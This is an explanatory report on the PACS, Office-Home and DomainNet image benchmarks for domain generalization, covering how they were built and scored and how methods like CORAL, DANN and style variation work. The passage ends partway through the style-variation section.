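# PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet: testing domain generalization with photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches

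## What is domain generalization, and what do these datasets ask of a model?

PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet are collections of labelled pictures that computer-vision researchers use to test image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Each collection shows the same kinds of object in several styles. PACS is named after its four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Researchers train a classifier on all the styles but one and test it on the remaining one. They treat the score as a measure of domain generalization, which is how well a method works under conditions that its training data did not cover.

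In the PACS sketch test, a researcher trains a classifier on labelled photos, paintings and cartoons from seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person), then tests it on line drawings of the same classes. Random guessing would be right about one time in seven. The drawings have no fur, no wood grain and almost no colour, so a classifier that learned to recognize dogs by their fur has little to use, while one that learned outlines may do well. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PACS, describes the aim as a more human-like model, for which "a dog is a dog" in any of the four styles.

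Office-Home applies the same test to 65 kinds of everyday objects, such as alarm clocks, beds and mugs, in four styles: art, clipart, product pictures without a background, and ordinary photos. DomainNet has 345 classes and six styles, including infographics and quick doodles. It is also much larger, with 586,575 images, compared with 15,588 in Office-Home and 9,991 in PACS.

### Domains and shifts

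A domain is a part of a dataset collected under one condition. In these three datasets the condition is usually a style, such as "sketch" in PACS. Each domain has its own probability distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions.

A style shift changes how objects are depicted but keeps the same classes. A deployment shift is a difference between the training data and the data a system receives once deployed, as when a hospital uses a diagnostic program trained on scans from other hospitals.

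Changing an image's style doesn't change its correct label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) observe in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that in most datasets of this kind, the domain changes the images but probably carries no information about the label. Colored MNIST is an exception. Its handwritten digits are red or blue, and the correlation between colour and label differs between domains, so a classifier that relies on colour will do well in one domain and badly in another. PACS has no such deliberate correlation, but a classifier can still rely on cues, such as texture, that are missing from a new style.

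### The objective, and why nobody can compute it

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, give the usual formal statement. There are M training domains, each a set of images and labels from its own distribution. The task is to find a function f, the classifier, that predicts well on a test domain that differs from all M and supplies no data for training:

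$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{te}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty for answering f(x) when the right label is y, and 𝔼 is the average over image-label pairs drawn from the test distribution, P_te. The goal is to find the classifier with the smallest average penalty on the unseen domain.

The trouble is that the average runs over a distribution from which the learner has no sample. Ordinary supervised learning has a milder form of the same trouble. There too the true average is out of reach, but the learner has n examples from the right distribution and can minimize the average loss on those instead:

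$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

When the training data come from several domains, empirical risk minimization (ERM) means pooling all the images and ignoring which domain each came from. If sketches are held out of PACS, for example, the model trains on all 6,062 photos, paintings and cartoons together. Li and colleagues called this baseline "Deep-All".

The argument for ERM requires training and test data to come from the same distribution, and domain generalization deliberately breaks that condition. A method therefore has to assume that something about the relation between images and labels stays the same from the training domains to the test domain. Methods differ in what they assume stays the same and in how they estimate it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can test such an assumption in advance, and that the same is true of ERM's assumption.

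*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), illustrates the difficulty with a toy example. In the training pictures, each shape has its own colour, so a classifier can reach 100% accuracy by using either shape or colour. If the test pictures then mix shapes and colours freely, the two rules give different answers, and nothing in the training data indicates which rule the designer intended.

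Training on several domains helps to the extent that it breaks up such coincidences. A painted dog and a cartoon dog may share little besides an outline, so training on both favours the outline as a cue. But three styles cannot rule out every bad cue, because one that holds in all three may be missing from a fourth. According to the textbook, domain generalization works in practice, but there is no rigorous theory of why and no guarantee about a new domain.

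### What the learner may see

Domain adaptation is related to domain generalization but easier, because researchers may use images from the target domain during training, usually without labels and sometimes with a few. In the PACS example, a model could learn what sketches look like from unlabelled sketches. Domain generalization allows no target images during training. Li and colleagues consider it the harder and more valuable setting, since users don't have to gather target data, which may be scarce for a rare style. Scores from the two settings are not comparable, and a method that uses any information from the held-out sketches counts as domain adaptation.

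That includes indirect information. If a researcher trains a model on photos, paintings and cartoons, tries twenty learning rates, and keeps the one that does best on sketches, the sketches have influenced the result even though the model never trained on them. Mucsányi and colleagues count this as leakage, meaning that the developer has received information early that should be available only after deployment. Researchers call the practice "oracle" model selection, where model selection is the rule for choosing such settings and when to stop training.

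A stricter version of the problem allows only one training domain instead of several. *PAPT++* (2026) uses this version on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, with each domain serving once as the only training domain and all the others as test domains. A classifier might be trained only on photos, then tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches.

PACS is too small to train a modern image network from scratch, so researchers almost always start with a pretrained network, one already trained on a much larger dataset. Pretraining supplies the starting weights (the network's adjustable numbers). The larger dataset is usually ImageNet, whose common version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. The network is usually a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition design with 50 layers.

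Researchers commonly adapt a pretrained network to new images in one of two ways. Fine-tuning updates all the weights. Linear probing freezes everything except the last layer, so the network represents images exactly as it did before and learns only how to map those representations to the new classes. Linear probing therefore relies more on pretraining, and less on the new training data, than fine-tuning does.

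Yu and colleagues point out that the formal definition of domain generalization does not address pretrained weights. If a network has already learned from more than a million labelled photos, the photos in PACS are hardly an "unseen" domain when they are held out, though the term fits sketches much better.

Zero-shot classification goes further and skips training on the dataset. It uses a model such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text to give a picture and a matching description similar representations. To classify a drawing, the user gives the model a phrase for each class, such as "a sketch of a dog" or "a sketch of a guitar", and picks the phrase whose representation is closest to the picture's. It is hard to be sure whether the pretraining data included similar pictures, because it was gathered from the web at such a large scale.

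### The score

For the three style datasets, as for their photo-only companions, the usual score is a leave-one-domain-out average. The researcher trains on all domains but one, tests on the one left out, repeats this for every domain, and averages the accuracies. Kritikos, Spanos and Voulodimos (2026), in *CrossFlowDG*, write it for a dataset with N domains as

$$\mathrm{LODO} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

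where R_i is the accuracy on domain i of a classifier trained on all the others. For PACS, N is 4.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with plain ERM and got 97.4% accuracy on photos, 86.1% on art paintings, 80.4% on cartoons and 77.1% on sketches. They report the average as 85.3%. This average covers results from four networks, each trained on a different set of images, and no single network was tested on all four as unseen styles.

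Every domain counts equally in the average. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists more than twice as many sketches as photos in PACS. If every image counted equally, the same four accuracies would average 83.1, about two points less, because sketches are the largest domain and, in these runs, the hardest. Neither weighting is wrong, but equal weighting by domain fits a view of domains as samples of the conditions a system might meet, so a style with more pictures should not matter more.

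The table compares results for the same ERM baseline from Yu and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026).

| Held-out domain | Images in it | Yu and colleagues | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1,670 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
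| Art painting | 2,048 | 86.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Cartoon | 2,344 | 80.4 | 77.9 | 80.8 |
| Sketch | 3,929 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 79.3 |
| Average | 9,991 in total | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.5 |

The averages are within half a point of one another, but the results for individual domains differ more. The art painting result varies by 3.4 points between columns, and cartoons are harder than sketches in one column but easier in the other two. Yu and colleagues report a margin of ±2.5 points for sketches, compared with ±0.1 for photos. That margin alone is reason to be cautious about a claim that a method is one point better on sketches.

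The average also dilutes gains, since a method that improves sketch accuracy by four points and changes nothing else raises the reported score by one. Kritikos and colleagues note that recent methods often pass 99% on photos, so a quarter of the PACS score has almost no room to improve. That quarter is also of the least practical interest, because a developer who needs a photo classifier can find plenty of photos.

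"Leave-one-domain-out" has a second use, which causes confusion. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also use it for a method of choosing settings, in which the researcher holds out each of the *training* domains in turn and keeps the settings that do best on average. If sketches are the test domain, this means holding out photos, then paintings, then cartoons, without using any sketches. This report uses the term only for the score.

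### The photo-only companions, and the question behind the score

Papers on domain generalization seldom report the style datasets alone. Two photo-only datasets usually appear beside them:

- VLCS has 10,729 photos of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people from four older image collections, which differ mainly in camera type, lighting and point of view.
- Terra Incognita has 24,788 photos of wild animals in ten classes, taken by automatic cameras at four fixed locations, with each location as a domain.

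Terra Incognita comes closest to the conditions of a working system. Biologists leave camera traps in the field and would like software to sort the pictures, including those from places where nobody has labelled any. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on photos from some camera locations in the American Southwest and tested it both there and at new locations in the same region, with largely the same animals. It got 19% of the images wrong at the familiar locations and 41% wrong at the new ones. They alternated training and test days to isolate the effect of location, because seasonal changes in vegetation and in the mix of species made the task harder still when they split the photos by date.

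Accuracy on Terra Incognita remains far below accuracy on PACS. The method of Kritikos and colleagues averages 92.1% on PACS and 58.0% on Terra Incognita, with the same network and pretraining. Part of that gap is unrelated to domain shift, since many of the wildlife pictures are dark or blurred and would be hard to label under any protocol. Still, a reader's impression of the method would be very different depending on which of the two results they saw.

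The motives researchers give are mostly of the second kind. Kritikos and colleagues open with cars that must drive in unfamiliar weather and regions, and with diagnostic systems that must cope with other patients and imaging equipment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also begin with hospitals and self-driving cars, but they doubt that some of the standard datasets reflect realistic situations at all. They remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few. Li and colleagues had defended the style domains by arguing that some styles have too few pictures to collect. That is a fair reason to care about sketches for their own sake, but it leaves open how much a classifier's success on sketches, after training on photos, paintings and cartoons, can tell us about how a system will perform with a new hospital, camera or season.

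## How were the three datasets made, and why was style chosen?

Before 2017, researchers tested domain generalization mostly on photographs. One popular dataset, Office, shows 31 kinds of office object in three domains: pictures from Amazon, from a good digital camera and from a webcam. Another, VLCS, combines four collections of photos. PACS and Office-Home, both from 2017, and DomainNet, from 2018, added paintings, clipart and drawings. Only the PACS paper argues for this choice.

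### The case for leaving photographs behind

Li and colleagues had two complaints about the photo datasets: they were too easy, and they posed a problem that nobody needed to solve.

To test how difficult VLCS was, they fine-tuned AlexNet, an early deep network pretrained on ImageNet, on pooled photos from three of the four VLCS collections and tested it on the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of test collection, it got 72.0% right, while the best earlier method designed for domain generalization got 68.6% and their own new method got 72.1%. They attributed their method's 0.1-point gain over AlexNet to the VLCS collections being so similar that a method for bridging differences between them could barely help.

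The earlier methods used fixed features, numbers that a pretrained network had computed once for each image, whereas plain training updated the whole network. So some of the 3.4 points may come from fine-tuning, which has little to do with how far apart the domains are.

They argued that the need for domain generalization depends on how many pictures exist. Photographs are so plentiful that a developer who wants a classifier for a new kind of photo can collect enough of that kind, or a set so varied that no kind is missing. For sketches and particular styles of art, too few pictures may exist to do this. A museum that wants software to recognize objects in one dead painter's work has only the paintings he left. If those are too few, it has to train on something else, and photos are the obvious choice.

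The argument that drawings are in short supply fits only part of Li and colleagues' test, because leave-one-domain-out also holds out the photos. The argument also dates from 2017, before image models were trained on web collections with many drawings.

### How Li and colleagues assembled PACS

Li and colleagues built PACS partly from older collections. They took object photos from Caltech256, photos and drawings from Sketchy, and more drawings from TU-Berlin, a collection gathered to study how people sketch objects. The paintings, the cartoons and some further photos came from Google Images.

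They then kept only the seven classes that all the sources shared. An image search can return pictures of nearly anything, so the limit must have come from the three research collections. The classes are four animals, a guitar, a house and a person. The makers chose this odd mix because pictures of each class existed in every style, and no application needs this particular set.

The sketches in this dataset come from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, so they are drawings that ordinary people made for research, usually a few lines showing one object on an empty background. A classifier that does well on them might still struggle with an architect's drawing or a book illustration.

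Li and colleagues describe the whole collection in a few sentences and report no procedure for checking what Google Images returned.

### Measuring the gap between styles

To show that PACS was harder than VLCS, the PACS paper measured the distance between domains in two ways, one using a network's representations of the images and the other using accuracy.

The representation measure begins with a network pretrained on ImageNet. For each image they recorded the activations in the network's seventh layer, a list of 4,096 numbers known as DeCAF7 features. They averaged these lists over all the images in a domain, which gives one list of averages, μ, for photos, another for sketches, and so on. Next they applied the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

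$$p(k) = \frac{e^{\mu_k}}{\sum_{l} e^{\mu_l}}$$

Here k runs over the features, and a feature that is strongly active on average across the domain gets a large share. Each domain is now a probability distribution, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, can compare a training domain p with a test domain q:

$$\mathrm{KLD}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p(k) \log \frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$$

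The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as p puts weight on features to which q gives little.

In a made-up example with three features (fur texture, round shapes and black outlines), photos have the averages (2, 1, 0) and sketches have (0, 1, 2). The softmax gives shares of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) for photos and the reverse for sketches, and the divergence between them is 1.15. A second photo collection with averages of (2, 1, 0.5) would have a divergence of only 0.01 from the first.

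The last step combines the divergences for all pairs of training and test domains:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \, \mathrm{KLD}(p_i \,\|\, q_j)$$

Here p_i is the distribution for the i-th of n training domains, and q_j is the distribution for the j-th of m test domains. The weight λ_i accounts for differences in the training domains' sizes. When sketches are held out of PACS, n is 3 and m is 1, so the formula becomes a weighted average of the divergences from photo to sketch, painting to sketch and cartoon to sketch.

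Li and colleagues computed this for every choice of held-out domain, and the average was clearly higher for PACS than for VLCS. They also plotted the features in two dimensions, where the PACS images separated by style but the VLCS photos were hard to tell apart by collection.

The measure is crude. It compares only the average features of each domain, so two domains with the same average but very different spreads would have a distance of zero. The mix of classes also affects the distance, because a domain with many people and few giraffes will have a different average from one with the opposite mix, even if the style is the same. The features also come from a network trained on photos, so the distance depends on how that network represents images.

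The accuracy measure is easier to interpret. For each domain, Li and colleagues compared a classifier trained and tested within that domain with one trained on all the other domains. The second classifier was less accurate by an average of 20.2 percentage points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS. If within-domain accuracy is a ceiling, as they assumed, a domain generalization method could recover at most this difference, and PACS offers about twice as much room for improvement as VLCS.

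That ceiling is an assumption, because a classifier trained within one domain sees only that domain's images, while the one it is compared with learns from three domains and may have far more examples. The size of the gap also depends on the network. Plain training on PACS averaged 67.1% with AlexNet, but the ResNet-50 results in the previous section average about 85%. Even if a ResNet-50 trained within each domain made no mistakes, crossing domains could lower accuracy by no more than about 15 points. The 20.2 figure supports the claim that PACS was harder than VLCS in 2017, but it no longer describes how much accuracy is lost when the style changes.

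### Office-Home

Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, worked on a different problem, which was how to label and search images in a new domain when they had plenty of pictures from it but no labels. They used hashing, which replaces each image with a short binary code, here usually 64 bits, so that similar images get similar codes. Comparing codes is much quicker than comparing pictures and takes little memory, which matters when searching a huge collection. They trained a network on labelled images from one domain and unlabelled images from the other, so that a clipart mug and a photographed mug would get similar codes.

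Venkateswara and colleagues needed a larger dataset to test their method because they considered Office and its variant Office-Caltech too small for training and evaluating deep networks. Office had about 4,100 images, with 2,816 in its Amazon domain and fewer than 1,300 in the other two combined. Office-Caltech had 2,533 images in ten classes.

Office-Home has around 15,500 images. Its Art domain mixes sketches, paintings, ornaments and other artistic depictions, and its Real-World domain contains ordinary photos. The Clipart images came from several clipart websites, and the Product images all came from amazon.com.

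For Art and Real-World, they downloaded public-domain images from sites such as DeviantArt, where artists post their work, and Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They then filtered the whole collection by hand for quality, size and content. They report that the hardest part was finding enough public-domain images of the same objects in all four domains.

"Style" only loosely describes what separates these domains. Office-Home's Product and Real-World images are both mostly photographs and differ mainly in their backgrounds. Its Art domain combines sketches and paintings, which PACS keeps apart. Testing a method on held-out paintings in PACS is therefore different from testing it on held-out Art in Office-Home, even though results tables often label both domains "A".

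The domains also differ in ways unrelated to artistic style, such as image size. The smallest clipart image is 18 by 18 pixels, and the largest Real-World photo is 6,500 by 4,900.

Venkateswara and colleagues reported how hard each domain is by itself, though they published no gap like the one Li and colleagues computed. They trained a simple linear classifier on fixed features from a pretrained network and tested it on other images from the same domain. Its accuracy was 66.4% on Product, 59.7% on Real-World, 54.0% on Clipart and 45.0% on Art. Low accuracy on held-out Art therefore reflects both the lack of training on that domain and the difficulty of the pictures themselves, and the leave-one-domain-out score cannot separate the two.

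They trained on one labelled domain and adapted to one other, rather than using leave-one-domain-out. This gives twelve ordered pairs, such as Art to Clipart and Clipart to Art. On these, the hashing method averaged 45.5%, compared with 44.9% for DANN, a well-known adaptation method that trains a network to make the two domains indistinguishable. On the older Office dataset, DANN had scored higher, with 75.2% to the hashing method's 73.0%. They attribute the reversal to DANN aligning the domains without regard to class, which may matter more with 65 classes than with 31.

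### DomainNet

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, also studied domain adaptation, but with several labelled domains to learn from and one unlabelled target domain. They said that existing datasets were small and that methods had almost stopped improving on them. Accuracy had reached about 90% on Office, 92% on the synthetic-to-real dataset Syn2Real, and 99% on Digit-Five, which combines five collections of digits.

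To build a larger dataset, the DomainNet team searched several image search engines for a class name combined with a style, such as "aeroplane painting". They did this for five of the six domains and collected 1.2 million images, many of them wrong. They hired 20 people to remove the wrong ones, assigned two people to each image, and kept only the images on which both agreed. The work took about 2,500 hours and left 423,500 images, a little over a third of the original number.

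If two annotators looked at every downloaded image, they made 2.4 million judgements, averaging less than four seconds each. That is long enough to notice that an image labelled "aeroplane" doesn't show one, but it leaves little time for borderline cases, and some errors remained.

The sixth domain, quickdraw, came from Quick, Draw!, an online game in which players draw a named object. The game stores each drawing as a series of timed points. Peng and colleagues joined the points into smooth strokes and took 500 drawings for each of the 345 classes, 172,500 in all. These drawings did not go through the search-and-filter process.

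The game also seems to have shaped the class list. Hugging Face's *DomainNet*, a copy of the dataset on a platform for sharing models and data, lists classes such as "squiggle", "zigzag", "animal migration" and "The Mona Lisa". These are more natural as prompts for a drawing game than as categories for a photo collection. For most classes, the style can change while the object stays the same, but for a few the two are hard to separate. The Mona Lisa is itself a painting, so a photo of it and a painting of it differ much less than a photo and a painting of a giraffe.

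Searching by style also means that a domain contains whatever the search engines returned for that word, minus the images annotators rejected. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) used an automatic classifier to sort images into natural, stylized and ambiguous, with a strict threshold for the first two labels. The classifier labelled 5.3% of the painting domain as natural and 4.0% of the photo domain, "real", as stylized. It labelled most of the "real" images ambiguous, but also two thirds of the Quick, Draw! doodles, so the ambiguous share probably reflects the strict threshold more than mixed-up domains. The misfiled images are too few to change what the domains mostly contain.

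Peng and colleagues do not explain why they chose styles for DomainNet. Their introduction gives weather, lighting, visual cues and "modalities" as examples of how training images can differ, but DomainNet has no weather or lighting domains. Convenience is a likely reason, because adding "painting" to a search is easy, while no search term reliably returns aeroplanes photographed by one particular camera.

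The table compares the three datasets, using the image counts of the versions that researchers now commonly use.

| | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Li and colleagues | Venkateswara and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
| Intended task | Domain generalization | Domain adaptation, with hashing | Domain adaptation from several sources |
| Classes | 7 | 65 | 345 |
| Domains | Photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | Art, clipart, product, real-world | Clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch |
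| Images | 9,991 | 15,588 | 586,575 |
| Sources | Caltech256, Sketchy, TU-Berlin, Google Images | DeviantArt, Flickr and similar sites; clipart sites; Amazon | Image search engines; the game Quick, Draw! |
| Checking | No procedure reported | Manual filtering for quality, size and content | Two annotators had to agree on each searched image |

### Why DomainNet has three different sizes

Published figures for the size of DomainNet differ. Peng and colleagues list 569,010 images in the table that compares their dataset with others, but the 423,500 images found by searching and 172,500 doodles they describe add up to about 596,000. Recent work usually gives 586,575.

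The first number, 569,010, is probably a mistake. It looks like a total of about 596,000 with the 9 and the 6 swapped. The counts by domain in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* add up to 596,006, which is consistent with the description.

DomainNet has 596,006 images in its original version and 586,575 in its cleaned version. TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library that also distributes datasets, uses the cleaned version. So does *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), which gives the same counts as TensorFlow.

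| Domain | Original | Cleaned | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 48,833 | 48,129 | 704 | 1.4% |
| Infograph | 53,201 | 51,605 | 1,596 | 3.0% |
| Painting | 75,759 | 72,266 | 3,493 | 4.6% |
| Quickdraw | 172,500 | 172,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Real | 175,327 | 172,947 | 2,380 | 1.4% |
| Sketch | 70,386 | 69,128 | 1,258 | 1.8% |
| Total | 596,006 | 586,575 | 9,431 | 1.6% |

The cleaning removed images from all five searched domains and none from the game. This suggests that the removed images were unwanted results of the web search, such as duplicates or pictures of the wrong thing, but the counts don't show why any image was removed.

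Both versions are still used. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* used the original counts in 2024, so two papers that both report accuracy on "DomainNet" may have tested on slightly different images. As a rough worst case, if a classifier got half of the cleaned paintings right and all of the removed paintings wrong, its accuracy would be 2.3 points lower on the original painting domain than on the cleaned one. Under the same assumptions, its average accuracy over the six domains would be about one point lower. That is too small to change the overall pattern of results, but it could reverse the order of two methods that are half a point apart.

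### What the makers of Office-Home and DomainNet had in mind

Office-Home and DomainNet came from work on domain adaptation. Domain generalization researchers later converted them by hiding the target images during training and reporting the leave-one-domain-out average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used all three datasets this way in their 2020 comparison.

The clearest example of DomainNet's original use is a public contest that Peng, Saenko and others organized the year after they introduced it. VisDA's *Visual Domain Adaptation Challenge* (2019) gave entrants labelled sketches, photos, doodles and infographics, and asked them to classify clipart and paintings. Entrants could also train on 34,019 unlabelled clipart images and 52,867 unlabelled paintings, and the rules allowed them to guess labels for these images automatically and train on the guesses. The organizers introduced the contest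 by saying that performance often drops in a "new deployment domain", although they ranked the entries on clipart and paintings.

Li and colleagues argued from the assumption that pictures in the target style were scarce, whereas the contest's organizers assumed that pictures were plentiful and only labels were missing. That was a fair description of DomainNet's paintings, since Peng and colleagues had downloaded tens of thousands of them. Researchers who now hold out those paintings during training are following a restriction that made sense for rare kinds of art, even though the dataset exists because its makers could find so many paintings.

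## Which methods did these datasets give rise to, and how do they work?

Every domain generalization method is based on a guess about what photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same object have in common. Some researchers look for it in a network's weights, and others in its features, the numbers that the network computes from each image. Others alter the training images so that a classifier cannot rely on their style. More recently, researchers have kept ordinary training and looked for weights that should still work when the domain changes. Some of the methods are older than PACS and began in domain adaptation, but the style datasets became a standard test for them.

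### Separating shared weights from domain-specific ones

Li and colleagues introduced a method along with PACS. They started from Undo-Bias, an earlier technique that treats the classifier for each training domain as a sum of two parts:

$$\Theta^{(i)} = \Theta^{(0)} + \Delta^{(i)}$$

Θ⁽⁰⁾ is a set of weights that all the domains share, and Δ⁽ⁱ⁾ is a correction for domain i alone. If the training domains are photos, paintings and cartoons, the photo correction is meant to capture whatever is peculiar to photos. After training, the researcher discards the corrections and uses Θ⁽⁰⁾ on sketches.

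Undo-Bias worked only for linear classifiers, so Li and colleagues extended it to every layer of AlexNet. An ordinary fully connected layer with H inputs and C outputs has a table of H × C weights. They gave each layer a stack of such tables, one for each of the S training domains and one shared by all. A short vector z then sets how much of each table goes into the layer for a given domain:

$$W^{(i)} = \mathcal{W} \times_3 z^{(i)}$$

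The symbol ×₃ means multiplying each table in the stack 𝒲 by the matching entry of z and adding up the results. For photos, z might be (0.3, 0, 0, 1), which gives the shared table plus 0.3 times the photo table. For the held-out sketches, z is (0, 0, 0, 1), which leaves only the shared table.

The stack has S + 1 times as many weights as an ordinary layer, so the network can overfit more easily. To shrink it, they used the Tucker decomposition, which builds a large block of numbers from a small core 𝒢 and a few matrices U that expand it:

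$$\mathcal{W} = \mathcal{G} \times_1 U_1 \times_2 U_2 \times_3 U_3$$

For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and a stack of four such tables has 67.1 million. With a core of 2,048 × 2,048 × 3, a size chosen here only for illustration, the decomposed version has 29.4 million. Li and colleagues note that their network had more weights to learn than plain AlexNet, despite the compression.

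The decomposition also lets each layer learn how much the domains should share. If the core needs only one slice in the domain direction, all the tables are multiples of one another. More slices mean less sharing. After training, the first three layers shared heavily and the last three shared little. The fifth layer shared more when sketches were held out than when they were in the training set, which fits the idea that sketches differ most from the other domains.

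On PACS the method averaged 69.2%, compared with 67.1% for plain fine-tuning on the pooled images. It gained 3.8 points on cartoons, 3.4 on sketches and 1.8 on photos, and lost 0.4 on paintings. On VLCS the result was nearly a tie, 72.1% against 72.0%, with gains of about 1.5 points on two of the photo collections and a loss of 2.8 on another.

They also tested the parts of the method separately. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 62.3% on PACS. Adding domain-specific weights to that layer raised the score to 62.6%, and compressing them raised it to 64.1%. Applying the whole method to every layer gave 69.2%. Most of this last gain comes from fine-tuning more layers, since plain fine-tuning of the whole network reached 67.1%, though they credit it to using the method throughout the network. Separating and compressing the weights adds about two points, whether in the last layer or in the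 whole network.

### Making features alike across domains

If a network's features have the same distribution for photos and cartoons of dogs, a classifier that works on one should work on the other. CORAL and DANN both train the network to make its feature distributions more similar across domains. Researchers first used them for domain adaptation, where unlabelled target images are available.

CORAL stands for correlation alignment. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned it into a penalty to use while training a deep network. For a batch of images from each domain, the network computes d features per image. The covariance matrix of a domain is a d × d table that records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. The penalty measures how far apart two such tables are:

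$$\ell_{\mathrm{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_A - C_B \rVert_F^2$$

C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices of the two domains, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Suppose the two features are fur texture and brown colour. Each has a variance of 1 in both domains, but their covariance is 0.8 in photos and 0 in cartoons, where a brown dog has no visible fur. The matrices differ by 0.8 in two entries, so the penalty is (0.64 + 0.64) / 16 = 0.08.

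The full training loss adds this penalty to the classification loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{CORAL}}$$

The weight λ balances the two terms, since either alone can go wrong. A network that minimized only the penalty could give every image the same features, which would make the penalty zero and the classifier useless. Sun and Saenko chose λ so that the two terms were about equal at the end of training. They tested the method on the photo dataset Office, using one domain for training and another as the target. Its accuracy averaged 72.1% over the six pairs, compared with 70.1% without adaptation. On one of these pairs, they also trained without the penalty, and the distance between the domains' covariances grew to more than 100 times what it was with the penalty.

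In domain generalization, there are no target images to align with, so researchers apply the penalty to pairs of training domains. If sketches are held out, the pairs are photos and paintings, photos and cartoons, and paintings and cartoons.

*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL captures only second-order statistics, so domains with the same covariances can still differ in more complicated ways. The penalty above also ignores each feature's average, because covariance measures variation around the average. Li and colleagues' distance between domains compared only averages, whereas the version of CORAL that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used for domain generalization compares both averages and covariances.

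DANN, short for domain-adversarial neural network, replaces the fixed formula with a second network. A feature extractor turns images into features, and a classifier predicts the object from them. The second network, the discriminator, tries to tell from the same features which domain the image came from. The three train together:

$$\min_{\theta,\sigma}\,\max_{\mu}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}(\theta,\sigma) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{domain}}(\theta,\mu)$$

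θ, σ and μ are the weights of the extractor, classifier and discriminator. Training adjusts μ to minimize the discriminator's loss, L_domain. It also adjusts θ to make L_domain large while keeping the classification loss small, with α setting the balance between the two.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a simple way to do this in ordinary training. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. Training normally uses the gradient to change each weight so that the loss falls, so reversing it makes the extractor change its features in ways that increase the discriminator's loss.

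The theory behind DANN is a bound on the error in the target domain. Writing P for the training domain, Q for the target and h for a classifier that chooses between two classes, it is

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \mathrm{err}_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + e$$

The distance d(P, Q) measures how well the classifiers being considered can tell the two domains apart, and e is the lowest combined error any one of them could reach on both. DANN tries to reduce d(P, Q). But Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, point out that this justification for DANN disappears when there are no target images. Aligning photos with cartoons reduces the distance between those two domains, which does not appear in the bound.

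They offer a replacement, which they adapted from earlier work. With several training domains P₁, P₂ and so on, it becomes

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \sum_i \varphi_i\,\mathrm{err}_{P_i}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,j} d(P_i,P_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\min_{S \in \mathcal{O}} d(S,Q) + e$$

The φᵢ are weights that add up to one, and 𝒪 is a set of reference distributions, such as the possible mixtures of the training domains. Aligning the training domains reduces the term with the maximum. The next term is the distance from the target to the closest reference distribution, such as the distance from sketches to the mixture of photos, paintings and cartoons that resembles them most. Alignment does not directly reduce this distance and may increase it, because a distribution belongs to 𝒪 only if it is no farther from the training domains, on average, than the two most distant training domains are from each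 other. As the training domains move closer together, fewer distributions meet this condition.

Making features alike across domains also causes problems when the domains have different mixes of classes. Suppose a quarter of the photos show people but only a twentieth of the sketches do. To make the two sets of features indistinguishable, a network has to give some sketches of other things the features of a photographed person. Sicilia and colleagues cite a proof that when the class mixes differ enough, making the features more alike while keeping the training error low raises the error in the target domain.

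### Varying the style of the training images

Researchers who vary style in training borrow a tool from style transfer, the technique that repaints a photo in the manner of, say, Van Gogh. Inside an image network, each layer has many channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern, such as a vertical edge or a patch of orange, appears at each position in the image. Style-transfer researchers found that the mean and standard deviation of each channel capture much of an image's style, while the arrangement of high and low values captures its content. Adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN) uses this to give image x the style of image y:

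$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

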